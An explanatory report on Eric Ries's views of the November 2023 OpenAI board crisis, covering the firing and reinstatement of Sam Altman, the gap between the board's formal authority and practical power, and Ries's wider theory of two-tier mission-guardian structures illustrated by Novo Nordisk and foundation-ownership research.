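# Eric Ries on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

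## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what did Ries say then?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given its board unusual rights so that a public mission could override the interests of investors. In November 2023 the board used those rights to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup* and advises company founders, gave nearly all of his explanation for this in interviews around the publication of his book *Incorruptible* in May 2026, two and a half years later. His only known comment from the time is a single sentence, reported in another writer's paraphrase.

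### The company and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its leaders came to believe they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and in March 2019 they announced a company, under the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a cap on returns, which for the first round was 100 times the sum invested. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

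The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came ahead of their own financial stake. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

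These rules gave the board formal authority, meaning the powers a company's legal documents grant to a body, such as dismissing the chief executive. The board had shrunk from eight directors in March 2019, five of them from outside the company, to six by November 2023. Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology. The outsiders needed one insider to form a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

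### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever scheduled a call with Altman for the next day. Altman joined at about noon on Friday from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Formula One race. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he expected to meet Sutskever but found the three outside directors on the call as well. Sutskever told Altman that the board was firing him. Brockman, whom the directors had left out of the meeting, learned in a separate call soon afterwards that he had lost his board seat, according to his posts, quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023).

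In a short public statement the same day, OpenAI (2023) said that a board review had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. The statement contained no example, and OpenAI declined to give the Associated Press one. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Employees therefore had no facts with which to judge the accusation of dishonesty. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later article summarising reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes directors who had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go.

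The Batch (2023), the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the directors briefed Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the for-profit company, only after telling Altman, and did not notify the other investors. OpenAI's management team found out from the public announcement. Brockman, whom the board had meant to keep as president, resigned that evening, and so did three senior researchers and dozens of other employees.

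The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She used the position to press for the return of Altman and Brockman, and on Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear would not simply carry out the board's decision either, and threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

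Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and the three researchers for a new AI research division under Altman, which gave employees who wanted to follow them a place to go. By mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees, by the count in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, had signed a letter in which they called for the board to resign and threatened to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired. Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Ries later told the podcaster Aakash, in *How to build a company that can’t be corrupted*, that the board acted while OpenAI was trying to close a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from employees and other holders of a private company.

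Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement in principle. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. At the end of the month Taylor (2023) wrote that the new board would focus on stabilising the company, recruiting more directors and improving its governance procedures, and that he intended to step away once this was done.

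### Ries's work and his interest in the matter

Ries became known for *The Lean Startup*, which taught founders to give customers a rough first version of a product early and improve it by trial. His later work is about what happens to companies after they succeed. He founded and chairs the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange that requires its listed companies to work towards long-term value and not only short-term profit. He also started Answer.AI, a laboratory that builds practical products on existing AI models, with the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard. Answer.AI later became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests.

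Well before the crisis, Ries had advised the founders of Anthropic, who had just left OpenAI, on how to govern their new company, which now competes directly with OpenAI. He describes his part as small and gives the founders all the credit for what followed. But when Aakash asked him whether Anthropic was handling governance better, he answered that he had played a role in it, "so of course I think it’s great". He therefore has an interest in how the two companies compare, though that does not make his comparisons wrong. He is open about his role in the later interviews, but in November 2023 The Batch introduced him to its readers only as a "startup guru".

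### What he said, and when

Ries had discussed company structure publicly before the OpenAI crisis. *Reflections on a movement* (Lenny's Podcast, 2023), his first interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, came out on 29 October 2023, nineteen days before the firing. It has chapters on founders who want to build ethical companies and on why "shareholder primacy", the doctrine that a corporation exists to enrich its shareholders, is wrong. Another chapter covers the "spiritual holding company", Ries's term for a separate body that looks after a company's purpose.

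Ries had his theory before the OpenAI crisis, so he did not invent it to fit the events, which counts in its favour. But someone who already holds a theory will tend to notice the features of a messy story that suit it.

Ries's one remark from the week of the crisis appeared in The Batch on 22 November, the day after the agreement. In a few lines of opinion at the end of a news report, the editors wrote that there was nothing normal about events at OpenAI but that, as Ries had said, cofounder breakups and sometimes even boardroom coups are part of startup life. The next sentence calls such events unnerving for the people who depend on the companies involved, but it is unclear whether that was Ries's view or the newsletter's own. It is also unclear whether Ries chose the word "coups". If he did, he was taking a side, because the word implies that the directors were plotting when they were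 using a right they held. The Batch did not say where or when he made the remark.

No original post on X or LinkedIn has turned up to settle the wording, nor has any other comment by Ries on the crisis from between November 2023 and early 2024. He may well have said more, in talks or in private. He might also have returned to the subject on his own podcast. The Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Curated conversations for the long-term* lists an undated episode on AI and governance with Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2019, but the episode's summary contains nothing about the firing.

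The contemporary record of Ries's views is thin. According to the paraphrase, he was telling people that founders fall out and boards remove chief executives, which he had often seen. It includes no judgement on whether the directors were right and doesn't mention the nonprofit structure, which others were already debating that week. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, wrote in the same issue of The Batch that the structure's failure was "glaring" and that investors and donors would now hesitate to fund organisations with novel structures. Ng was glad that employees had reversed the board's decision, but conceded that at most companies, a fired chief executive rallying the staff and getting the job back would be a sign of awful governance. It is unknown whether Ries agreed with any of this in 2023.

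On 12 December 2023, three weeks after the crisis, Howard (2023) announced Answer.AI in *A new old kind of R&D lab*, with $10 million from the venture firm Decibel and Ries as founding director. Howard presented Ries as an expert on governance who was writing a book about how companies can keep to a long-term strategy, and reported his view that the right corporate governance is the foundation for doing so. The announcement mentions OpenAI as a developer of advanced AI but doesn't mention the crisis, and its only quotation from Ries is about how research and product development should inform each other. A launch announcement is an odd place to criticise another company, so the omission proves little about his view of the crisis. The announcement does show that he was thinking about governance in those weeks and had begun work on the book.

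Ries's next statements on record come from interviews around the release of *Incorruptible*, which came out on 26 May 2026, according to the Long Now Foundation's profile *Eric Ries*. The conversation with Aakash is undated, but in it Aakash says OpenAI had "just converted" to a PBC, a change that OpenAI's *Our structure* dates to 28 October 2025, and he cites a page number from the new book. The interview therefore took place in late 2025 at the earliest, and more probably in 2026. The second interview with Rachitsky, Lenny's Newsletter's *How to build a company that withstands any era* (2026), dates from 10 May 2026.

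Ries was wary of the subject in both interviews. When Rachitsky first brought up OpenAI, about half an hour in, Ries put it off because the business was "insanely complicated" and he wanted to begin with simpler companies. When Rachitsky asked again almost forty minutes later, Ries called OpenAI "a really hard case study to learn from" because the story was so bizarre and depended on outsized personalities such as Altman and Elon Musk, an early backer who had left the board in 2018. He told Aakash that OpenAI was a "funky example" and that it was hard to know what lessons to draw from it.

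By this point, Ries was treating the firing as one of several crises at OpenAI. He told Aakash that the company had been anything but stable and had gone through "two or three crises" that almost ended it, but he did not list them. With Rachitsky, he used the same number to date the departure of Anthropic's founders, which he placed "two or three OpenAI crises ago, depending on how you count". The phrase is too loose to support a chronology.

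In 2023 Ries described a boardroom coup as part of startup life, but in 2026 he called OpenAI's story "singular and strange". The two remarks are consistent if the first is about how often founders lose their jobs and the second is about the circumstances of Altman's firing. Ries does think founders often lose their jobs. He told Rachitsky, citing Harvard Law School, that only 20 percent of founders at conventionally governed venture-backed companies are still chief executive three years after going public. Altman's case fits that pattern badly, since OpenAI was neither public nor conventionally governed, and he got his job back.

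By 2026 Ries also knew that Altman had stayed, that OpenAI had changed its legal form and that Anthropic had prospered, and he had a book about corporate structure to promote. Moments after cautioning Aakash about drawing lessons, he named what he considered a big mistake in OpenAI's design, which was that the company "only ever had one board".

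## Why did Ries think the board could not make the firing stick?

Ries objected to "one board" because the same directors guarded the nonprofit's mission and supervised the business, with nobody above them. He was comparing OpenAI with companies where a separate body of trustees oversees the board. He then briefly told Aakash why the firing failed.

The board was responsible for hiring and firing the chief executive, and Altman "used to brag about that" as a reason to trust him. But the directors acted in the middle of a tender offer that, according to Ries, Altman had personally negotiated and that was about to make the employees millions. Microsoft had no notice, and the other investors "were all tied to Sam". So the board had "power on paper", but the actual power lay with the employees, the investors and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing.

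Ries distinguishes formal authority from practical power, the ability to make a decision hold. Practical power depends on who can leave, withhold money or stop supplying the company. A board can have the legal right to dismiss someone and still find that the company will fall apart if it does.

Ries's version of Altman's boast is slightly inaccurate. Fast Company Middle East reported that when Altman was asked in 2023 whether the world should trust him, he answered "You shouldn't" and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important". He was telling people to rely on the board instead of on him. But he did present the board's power to fire him as a safeguard, which is the part that matters to Ries's argument. When the subject came up at Davos in January 2024, Altman replied, "The board did that", according to Fortune (2024).

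Altman has since come close to Ries's view. On a podcast he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider reported the remark from the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. So the directors still had their formal authority when they reversed their own decision.

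### Who could undo the decision

The directors had unusually strong formal powers. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) quotes Karen Brenner of New York University's business school as saying that they could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". Shareholders can normally vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not.

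| Party | Formal rights | What it could withhold | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors | Altman's reinstatement and its own resignations | Fired Altman, then negotiated his return |
| Employees | None over the board as a group | Their work and know-how | Nearly all threatened to quit |
| Microsoft | No board seat, despite investing $13 billion | Computing power | Offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him |
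| Other investors | No say in the company's decisions | Future funding | At least one was ready to back a new company under Altman |

Ries is right about the timing of the tender offer. The venture firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that it was due to end at the beginning of December, about two weeks after the firing, and that the buyers had not yet wired the money. She judged the deal "as good as dead without Altman back at OpenAI".

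The deal resumed after Altman returned. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. OpenAI had completed the sale at the same valuation by mid-February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Ries's statement that all the employees were about to make millions is probably an exaggeration. A billion dollars divided equally among some 750 employees comes to about $1.3 million each, and start-up shares are never spread equally. Outside investors could also sell in the offer. But many employees stood to make a lot of money, and the shares they kept were also at risk. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of a podcast interview, quotes Keach Hagey as saying that employees thought their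 equity would be worthless without Altman, who had built the relationships with investors. That fits Ries's claim that Altman negotiated the tender offer himself, but doesn't establish it.

Money was not the only motive. In their letter, quoted in Fortune (2023), the employees said the directors had "undermined our mission and our company" and accused them of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. Sutskever's behaviour is also hard to explain by money. He held equity both when he voted to fire Altman and when he signed the letter three days later, and he testified in October 2025 that he had not been worried about losing it.

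Ries also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he recalled it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Even an employee who believed in the mission and owned no shares could sign a letter against a board that talked like this.

Employees were also hearing from people with a stake in the result. Shontell understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the letter. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Loyalty, fear for the company and the prospect of a payout were all reasons for employees to want Altman back, so we can't tell from the number of signatures which mattered most.

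Confino, citing Axios, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before the public did. At the 2026 trial, Nadella testified that he had known nothing beforehand and that a director should have contacted him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". He called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported.

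Confino thought Microsoft's greatest leverage was the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on. But Nadella testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core technology, so cutting off the computing power would have hurt Microsoft's own products. At the trial, Nadella instead described an effort to hire people. California Insider reported that by the day after the firing, he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house the departing team. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That is about a third of OpenAI's value as implied by the tender offer.

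The job offers also made the employees' threat believable, because they could leave together for a company that already had the computers. Microsoft's influence then extended to the choice of directors. In messages with Altman after the firing, Nadella objected to two candidates for the new board, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

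Ries's claim that the other investors were "all tied to Sam" is the least precise part of his account. Thrive was leading the tender offer, and Vinod Khosla, whose firm had also invested, wrote on social media that he was prepared to fund a new company under Altman and Brockman. Neither fact proves that every investor was personally loyal to Altman. But even investors who weren't had a financial reason to want him back. Shontell thought their stakes could fall to zero without him and Brockman.

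### Would a second board have helped?

The evidence on practical power mostly supports Ries. His claim that OpenAI's mistake was to have one board is harder to test, but it has independent support in *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, which the business school INSEAD published in INSEAD Knowledge while the three-person interim board was still in place. The article argues that the founders should have given the for-profit company its own mission, rules and board when they created it in 2019. Instead, the same directors ran both organisations with the same duties, and no investor had a seat. The article called the board "set up to fail". Both INSEAD and Ries propose two layers, though INSEAD would add a board below the existing one and Ries would add trustees above it.

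Neither explains how a second board would have kept Altman out. Employees could still have resigned, and Microsoft could still have offered them jobs. A separate business board, with experienced directors and perhaps an investor or two, might have been closer to Microsoft and the staff and so better able to carry out the firing. But it might equally have sided with Altman, and the trustees would then have had to fight it too. Ries did not discuss any of this with Aakash.

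OpenAI has largely kept the arrangement he criticises. Courthouse News reported that at the time of the trial in May 2026, the nonprofit's board had eight members, seven of whom made up the whole board of the for-profit company.

### Other explanations

Andrew Ng also blamed the structure, but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *What's Next for OpenAI*, his letter in The Batch, he wrote that the arguments for such novel structures "fell apart in the case of OpenAI". Ries thinks OpenAI's protections were incomplete and wants stronger ones. They also disagree about the employees' letter, which Ng welcomed as proof that "employees have power". Ries gives that power as a reason the board lost.

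OpenAI's design helps explain why the directors acted with so little support, since nothing obliged them to consult the people funding the company. But a conventional board that fires a popular founder can also lose its staff and investors, so the odd structure can't be the whole explanation. Ng also wrote that the board had nearly destroyed a great deal of value "for no apparent reason", which was a fair description in November 2023 but no longer is.

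In December 2023 Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the aim of the firing had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", according to Fortune (2023). PYMNTS reported that in May 2024 she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his involvement in OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. She repeated the ChatGPT claim under oath in May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

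Ries's account leaves out a problem that McCauley described in her testimony. She had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". On this view, the board's authority was weak long before anyone threatened to resign, because the directors depended on Altman for the facts they needed to supervise him. A second board that relied on him for information would have had the same problem. Toner and McCauley are defending their own decision, but Sutskever, who regretted the firing within days, confirmed in 2025 that he had written at the time that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying".

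Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, argued during the crisis that the board had "botched its role badly", but that this was a poor reason to give up on nonprofit oversight, since someone still had to weigh the company's commercial interests against the public's. He did not think better communication would have saved the directors, who were "never going to win a fight" with such a popular chief executive. This view is close to Ries's. A week later, in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, Newton put more weight on the directors' conduct and wrote that "in the end their silence doomed them".

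The later evidence fits this second version better. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo against Altman, yet she and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Ries's list of who held practical power explains why the board needed allies, but the board started with two important ones, Murati and Sutskever, and lost both within three days.

### Could better preparation have changed the outcome?

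Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, but he testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Secrecy was part of the problem. He feared a leak, so he sent his 52-page memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down. Newton's sources told him that once the directors had a majority, they hurried to act before Altman found out. Involving more people in the preparation would have made a leak more likely.

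The directors could have waited two weeks for the tender offer to close, and employees would then have had their money. But the buyers would have paid a price based on Altman's leadership while the directors were secretly planning to remove him, and might well have sued.

Telling Microsoft earlier would have removed one of Nadella's grievances but might not have won his support. He complained that he could not get a straight answer from the directors. But California Insider also reported that the directors cited a pattern of lying and concerns about safety, and that Nadella was unconvinced and suspected jealousy or miscommunication.

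The board's best chance of making the firing stick was probably to win over its own executives. At one meeting, Murati and her colleagues told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Murati already knew much of the case against Altman. If the directors had agreed with her in advance on what to tell employees, and had checked the evidence well enough to show it, they might have kept her and some of the staff. But the evidence in Sutskever's memo had not been checked that well. He admitted that he had relied on second-hand information from Murati without checking it with the other people involved.

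The directors also needed a way to keep OpenAI running if many employees left anyway. They discussed a merger with Anthropic only after the firing, when OpenAI was already in crisis. The merger could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", as Drew reported from Sutskever's deposition.

The directors had some leverage even with so little preparation. Altman's side originally wanted them all to resign, according to Newton. By holding out for a few days, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, gained a say in choosing the new directors and secured an independent investigation. With a prepared case and Murati's support, they could probably have got more, though perhaps still not Altman's departure.

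## What does Ries think a structure needs to protect a mission?

Ries's complaint about OpenAI's single board comes from his general theory of why companies abandon their founding purpose. He based the theory mostly on businesses outside AI, such as the retailer Costco and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

Ries's theory starts with financial gravity, his name for the pressure that pulls successful companies away from their founding purpose. He told Aakash that it works largely through people's expectation, often unconscious, that they will get ahead if they adopt the values of those who have more than they do. If a company raises its prices a little and gets away with it, the share price goes up, investors build the extra profit into their forecasts, and managers have to find another increase next time. Success makes the pressure worse, because a more valuable company is more tempting to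 exploit.

Ries doesn't think blaming greed helps. He told Lenny's Newsletter that gravity acts on every bridge, so an engineer who wants to know why one fell looks for faulty bolts. His example of a faulty structure is Vectura, a British maker of inhaled medicines. By his account, its directors could have kept the company independent or sold it to a private equity firm for 155 pence a share. They sold it to the tobacco company Philip Morris for 165 pence because they believed they had a duty to take the highest bid. Ries tells founders that an ordinary American charter would force them to do the same. That is too strong, since courts in Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, have let boards refuse a high bid in favour of a long-term plan.

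Ries's remedy combines ethos, a purpose that people in the company really hold, with integrity, a structure strong enough that the company keeps its promises under pressure. He likes the word "integrity" because it describes both an honest person and a sound bridge. A founder's promise is worth little if investors can replace the founder next month. But a structure can't supply a purpose that nobody holds. In *I'm Eric Ries, author of "The Lean Startup" and new book "Incorruptible"*, a question-and-answer session on the forum Hacker News in June 2026, Ries compared such a structure to a shell that "can only protect what is within".

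### Why a stated mission is not enough

When a company says it is serious about something, Ries wants to see an apparatus equivalent to the one that produces its quarterly reports. He once asked a former Google employee, who had worked there for about 13 years, how likely the company was to file its next quarterly report on time, and the man said 100 percent. When Ries asked how sure he was that Google would never accidentally kill someone and cover it up, he said 90 or 95 percent. Ries attributes the difference to Google's "massive, unbelievably expensive apparatus" for producing the report, while "don't be evil" was only a slogan.

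Comparing the slogan "don't be evil" with Google's quarterly reporting is a little unfair. A quarterly report has a deadline and a fixed form, and regulators punish companies that fail to file one, while "evil" is much harder to define. But the difference also supports Ries's argument, because Google built its reporting system under rules that outsiders enforce. He thinks the slogan lacked what could fairly be called governance capacity, though he is not known to use the phrase.

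Robert Wood Johnson II, who took control of Johnson & Johnson in 1932, wrote a credo that put patients, doctors and nurses first, employees second, communities third and shareholders last. He had it carved into limestone blocks eight feet high, and according to Ries he fired his son and a cousin for violating it. The blocks stayed in place after his death, but, as Ries puts it, "stone doesn't enforce itself". Ries says scandals followed from the 1980s onwards, the worst being asbestos in the baby powder, which he accuses the company of covering up. Johnson & Johnson denies that its talc contained asbestos.

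Ries told Aakash this story as a warning that good structure cannot create an ethos, but it is better evidence that structure is needed. Johnson & Johnson had a clear ethos and a leader willing to enforce it, but in Ries's account, nobody took over enforcing it when that leader died.

### What the structure has to contain

Ries calls whoever has that job the mission guardian. He accepts a founder with extra votes, as at Google and Facebook, as a temporary guardian until something more permanent is in place. He prefers a two-tier structure, in which a separate foundation or trust oversees the board that runs the for-profit company. He compares this to a government with several branches, and considers a single decision-making body "intrinsically unstable". A board that has to raise money and satisfy investors is exposed to financial gravity, so he wants people outside the business to judge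 whether it is keeping to the mission.

In the interview with Rachitsky, Ries counted OpenAI's nonprofit as a mission guardian too. By his definitions, then, OpenAI had a guardian but no second tier.

He also wants guardians who can respond to new threats and appoint their successors. Costco relies instead on rules written into its own structure, which Ries calls a "governance fortress". Investor attacks occasionally remove one of these rules, and Costco has no way to restore it. Employees can be the guardians, as they are at the British retailer John Lewis and the Spanish cooperative group Mondragon, but Ries considers a foundation or a perpetual purpose trust simpler for most founders. The trustees of a perpetual purpose trust look after the company's purpose and have no financial interest in the company.

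Guardians can also stray from the mission, so someone has to be able to hold them accountable. Ries likes the purpose trust because it can include a "purpose protector", a separate person whose job is to sue the trustees if they stray. An independent judge then decides who is right.

Timing matters more to Ries than the choice of protections. He describes a founder who asks about protections when incorporating and whose lawyer says to find customers first. Venture investors later advise waiting, and the next round of investors worries that an unusual structure will make it hard to raise money. When the founder asks again just before the company goes public, the finance chief says there is no longer time. Ries says, "It is always too early until it's too late." Each round of funding adds people who can say no, so he tells founders to write the protections into the charter while they still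 have few investors. The foundation itself can come years later, though the charter might already pledge it 10 percent of the shares, 1 percent of future revenue and a board seat.

Ries's own company, Answer.AI, has no second tier yet. He and Howard are its mission guardians, and Howard controls the votes and the board. Ries told Aakash that they would add a separate body as the company grew but that it "hasn't been necessary yet". That sounds a lot like the lawyers' advice he warns founders about, although Howard's control should make it easier to add trustees later.

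### Novo Nordisk

Ries's favourite example of a two-tier structure is the Nordisk Insulin Laboratory. Marie Krogh, a Danish doctor, had diabetes, which was then fatal. In the early 1920s she heard that researchers in Canada had isolated insulin, and she persuaded her husband August, a Nobel laureate, to extend a trip so that they could go there. The couple asked the Canadians for a licence to make insulin in Denmark. Everyone involved worried that a future owner would be tempted to charge patients as much as it could, so the Kroghs set up the laboratory as a business with a nonprofit parent.

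Ries says the Novo Nordisk Foundation has guarded the mission for more than a hundred years, though today's company and foundation date from 1989, when Nordisk merged with its rival Novo and their foundations combined. According to Fortune (2025), the foundation has 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's share capital but 77 percent of the votes, so other investors can't outvote it.

In the early 2000s the foundation's trustees stopped the company from doing what Ries called "something really stupid". He didn't name the deal to Aakash, but a reader of *Incorruptible* wrote in the Hacker News discussion that it was a proposed takeover by the Swiss biotechnology company Serono in 2004. Ries said blocking the deal cost people money and made them angry, but protected the research that led to Novo's GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy. He says the trustees' decision eventually created more than $500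 billion of shareholder value.

That figure deserves far less confidence. It fits Novo's market value near its peak in 2024, but the same reader gave a share price of about $43 in June 2026, which makes the company worth about $190 billion at roughly 4.4 billion shares. Shareholders have also received dividends, but a takeover would have given them something for their shares too, which they could have invested elsewhere. Ries also has to assume that the new owner would have dropped the GLP-1 research, which nobody can know. His more modest claim, that the trustees could refuse a deal others wanted and that their refusal held, is better supported.

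### Where the survival figure comes from

Ries also told Aakash that companies owned by foundations are six times as likely as other companies to reach their fiftieth year, with survival rates of 60 percent and 10 percent. He has cited academic research for this but did not name a study in these interviews. Corporate Rebels, a website about unconventional companies, attributes the same sixfold advantage to Copenhagen Business School, but at 40 years.

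The school's researchers wrote two versions of what is evidently the same study. The unfinished draft, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), has Ries's percentages, but for age 40. The published version, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), gives half the draft's figure for foundation-owned companies.

| Source | Age of company | Foundation-owned survivors | Other survivors | Ratio |
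|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ries, speaking to Aakash | 50 years | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 |
| Børsting and colleagues (draft) | 40 years | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 |
| Thomsen and colleagues (published) | 40 years | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |

The draft's cover is dated nine months after the journal accepted the paper, but the draft is probably the older version because it still has placeholders for sample sizes. Ries's number most likely comes from this draft, directly or through someone else. The published figure, a threefold advantage, is the better one to use.

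From 2003 to 2012, Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies and compared them with about 50,000 others. They left out financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned companies were still much larger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38 at the others.

A more serious problem is that companies rarely start out under a foundation. A typical founder donates the shares late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting the business, so companies that failed young could not join the foundation group. The researchers partly dealt with this by looking only at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80 percent of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30 percent of those owned by foundations. Selection could still explain some of the gap, because some foundations arrive even later than year 30 and founders may choose them for companies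 that are already stable. The researchers thought such selection effects "very likely" and did not claim to have shown that foundations cause survival. When they controlled for size and profits, they found no significant difference in how likely foundation-owned and family-owned companies were to close or be taken over.

Survival is also a poor measure of what Ries cares about. The study did not check whether the surviving companies had kept to their missions. It also counted a company as dead if it merged into another, even if its owners sold it happily at a high price, and many foundations exist partly to prevent such sales. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* comes a little closer to measuring what matters to Ries. It covers 28 countries and reports that foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance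 measures. But a company can score well on these measures without staying faithful to its founder's purpose.

Ries goes further and says these companies make more money for investors, which the Danish study did not test. Its lead author, Steen Thomsen, has made a weaker claim. He wrote for Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind the brewer Carlsberg, that research finds these companies competitive on profitability and valuation. He also urged caution because there are so few of them, perhaps 4,300 independent companies worldwide. Foundations have an interest in the research, and nine of them, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the Danish project under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence.

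### Selection bias and drifting foundations

Readers raised similar doubts on Hacker News. One who had just finished the book said its claim that good companies beat the market "feels like heavy selection bias". Another recalled Jim Collins's *Good to Great*, a 2001 bestseller whose model companies included Circuit City and Fannie Mae, both of which later got into serious trouble. Ries replied to the second reader that companies change after a book is printed, and that he had used each one to illustrate a concept without idealising it. That is a reasonable defence of the stories, but illustrations can't show that the structure works. His case therefore depends on the survival research, whose main weakness is also selection bias.

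Another reader asked about the Ford and Hewlett foundations, which he thought had drifted from their founders' visions despite having no profit motive. Ries agreed that foundations on their own can drift, and said the book has examples. He thinks a foundation paired with a company lasts, because the foundation looks after the purpose while the company has to perform. Someone then raised Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has both a foundation and a company, but which many people complain has strayed from its mission. Ries has no known reply. Based on his own principles, he could say that the structure kept Mozilla independent but could not supply good judgement or a shared purpose. That would be consistent, but if he blames every failure of a two-tier company on its ethos, no example could count against the structure.

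### Would trustees have made a difference at OpenAI?

Ries has not explained how a second tier would have coped with the practical power of OpenAI's employees, investors and main supplier, so any answer is an inference from his principles.

Trustees would probably not have kept Altman out once the crisis began, because they would have added formal authority, which the directors already had plenty of. A purpose protector could have gone to court, but the crisis was over in five days. Trustees also could not have given employees a different idea of the mission. Ries says that a structure protects an ethos people already hold, and most of OpenAI's staff believed the directors were damaging the mission.

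They could have done more in the years before. If OpenAI had set up a separate body in 2019, before Microsoft had much leverage, that body might have refused to let the company depend so heavily on one supplier. It might also have put conditions on share sales, so that employees' payouts depended less on one man staying. Refusals like these are easier to enforce than a dismissal. Novo's trustees only had to say no, and everyone could go back to work as before, whereas OpenAI's directors needed hundreds of people to carry on under a new chief executive. But the refusals would have left OpenAI with less money and computing power, and it might have lost its researchers to richer rivals.

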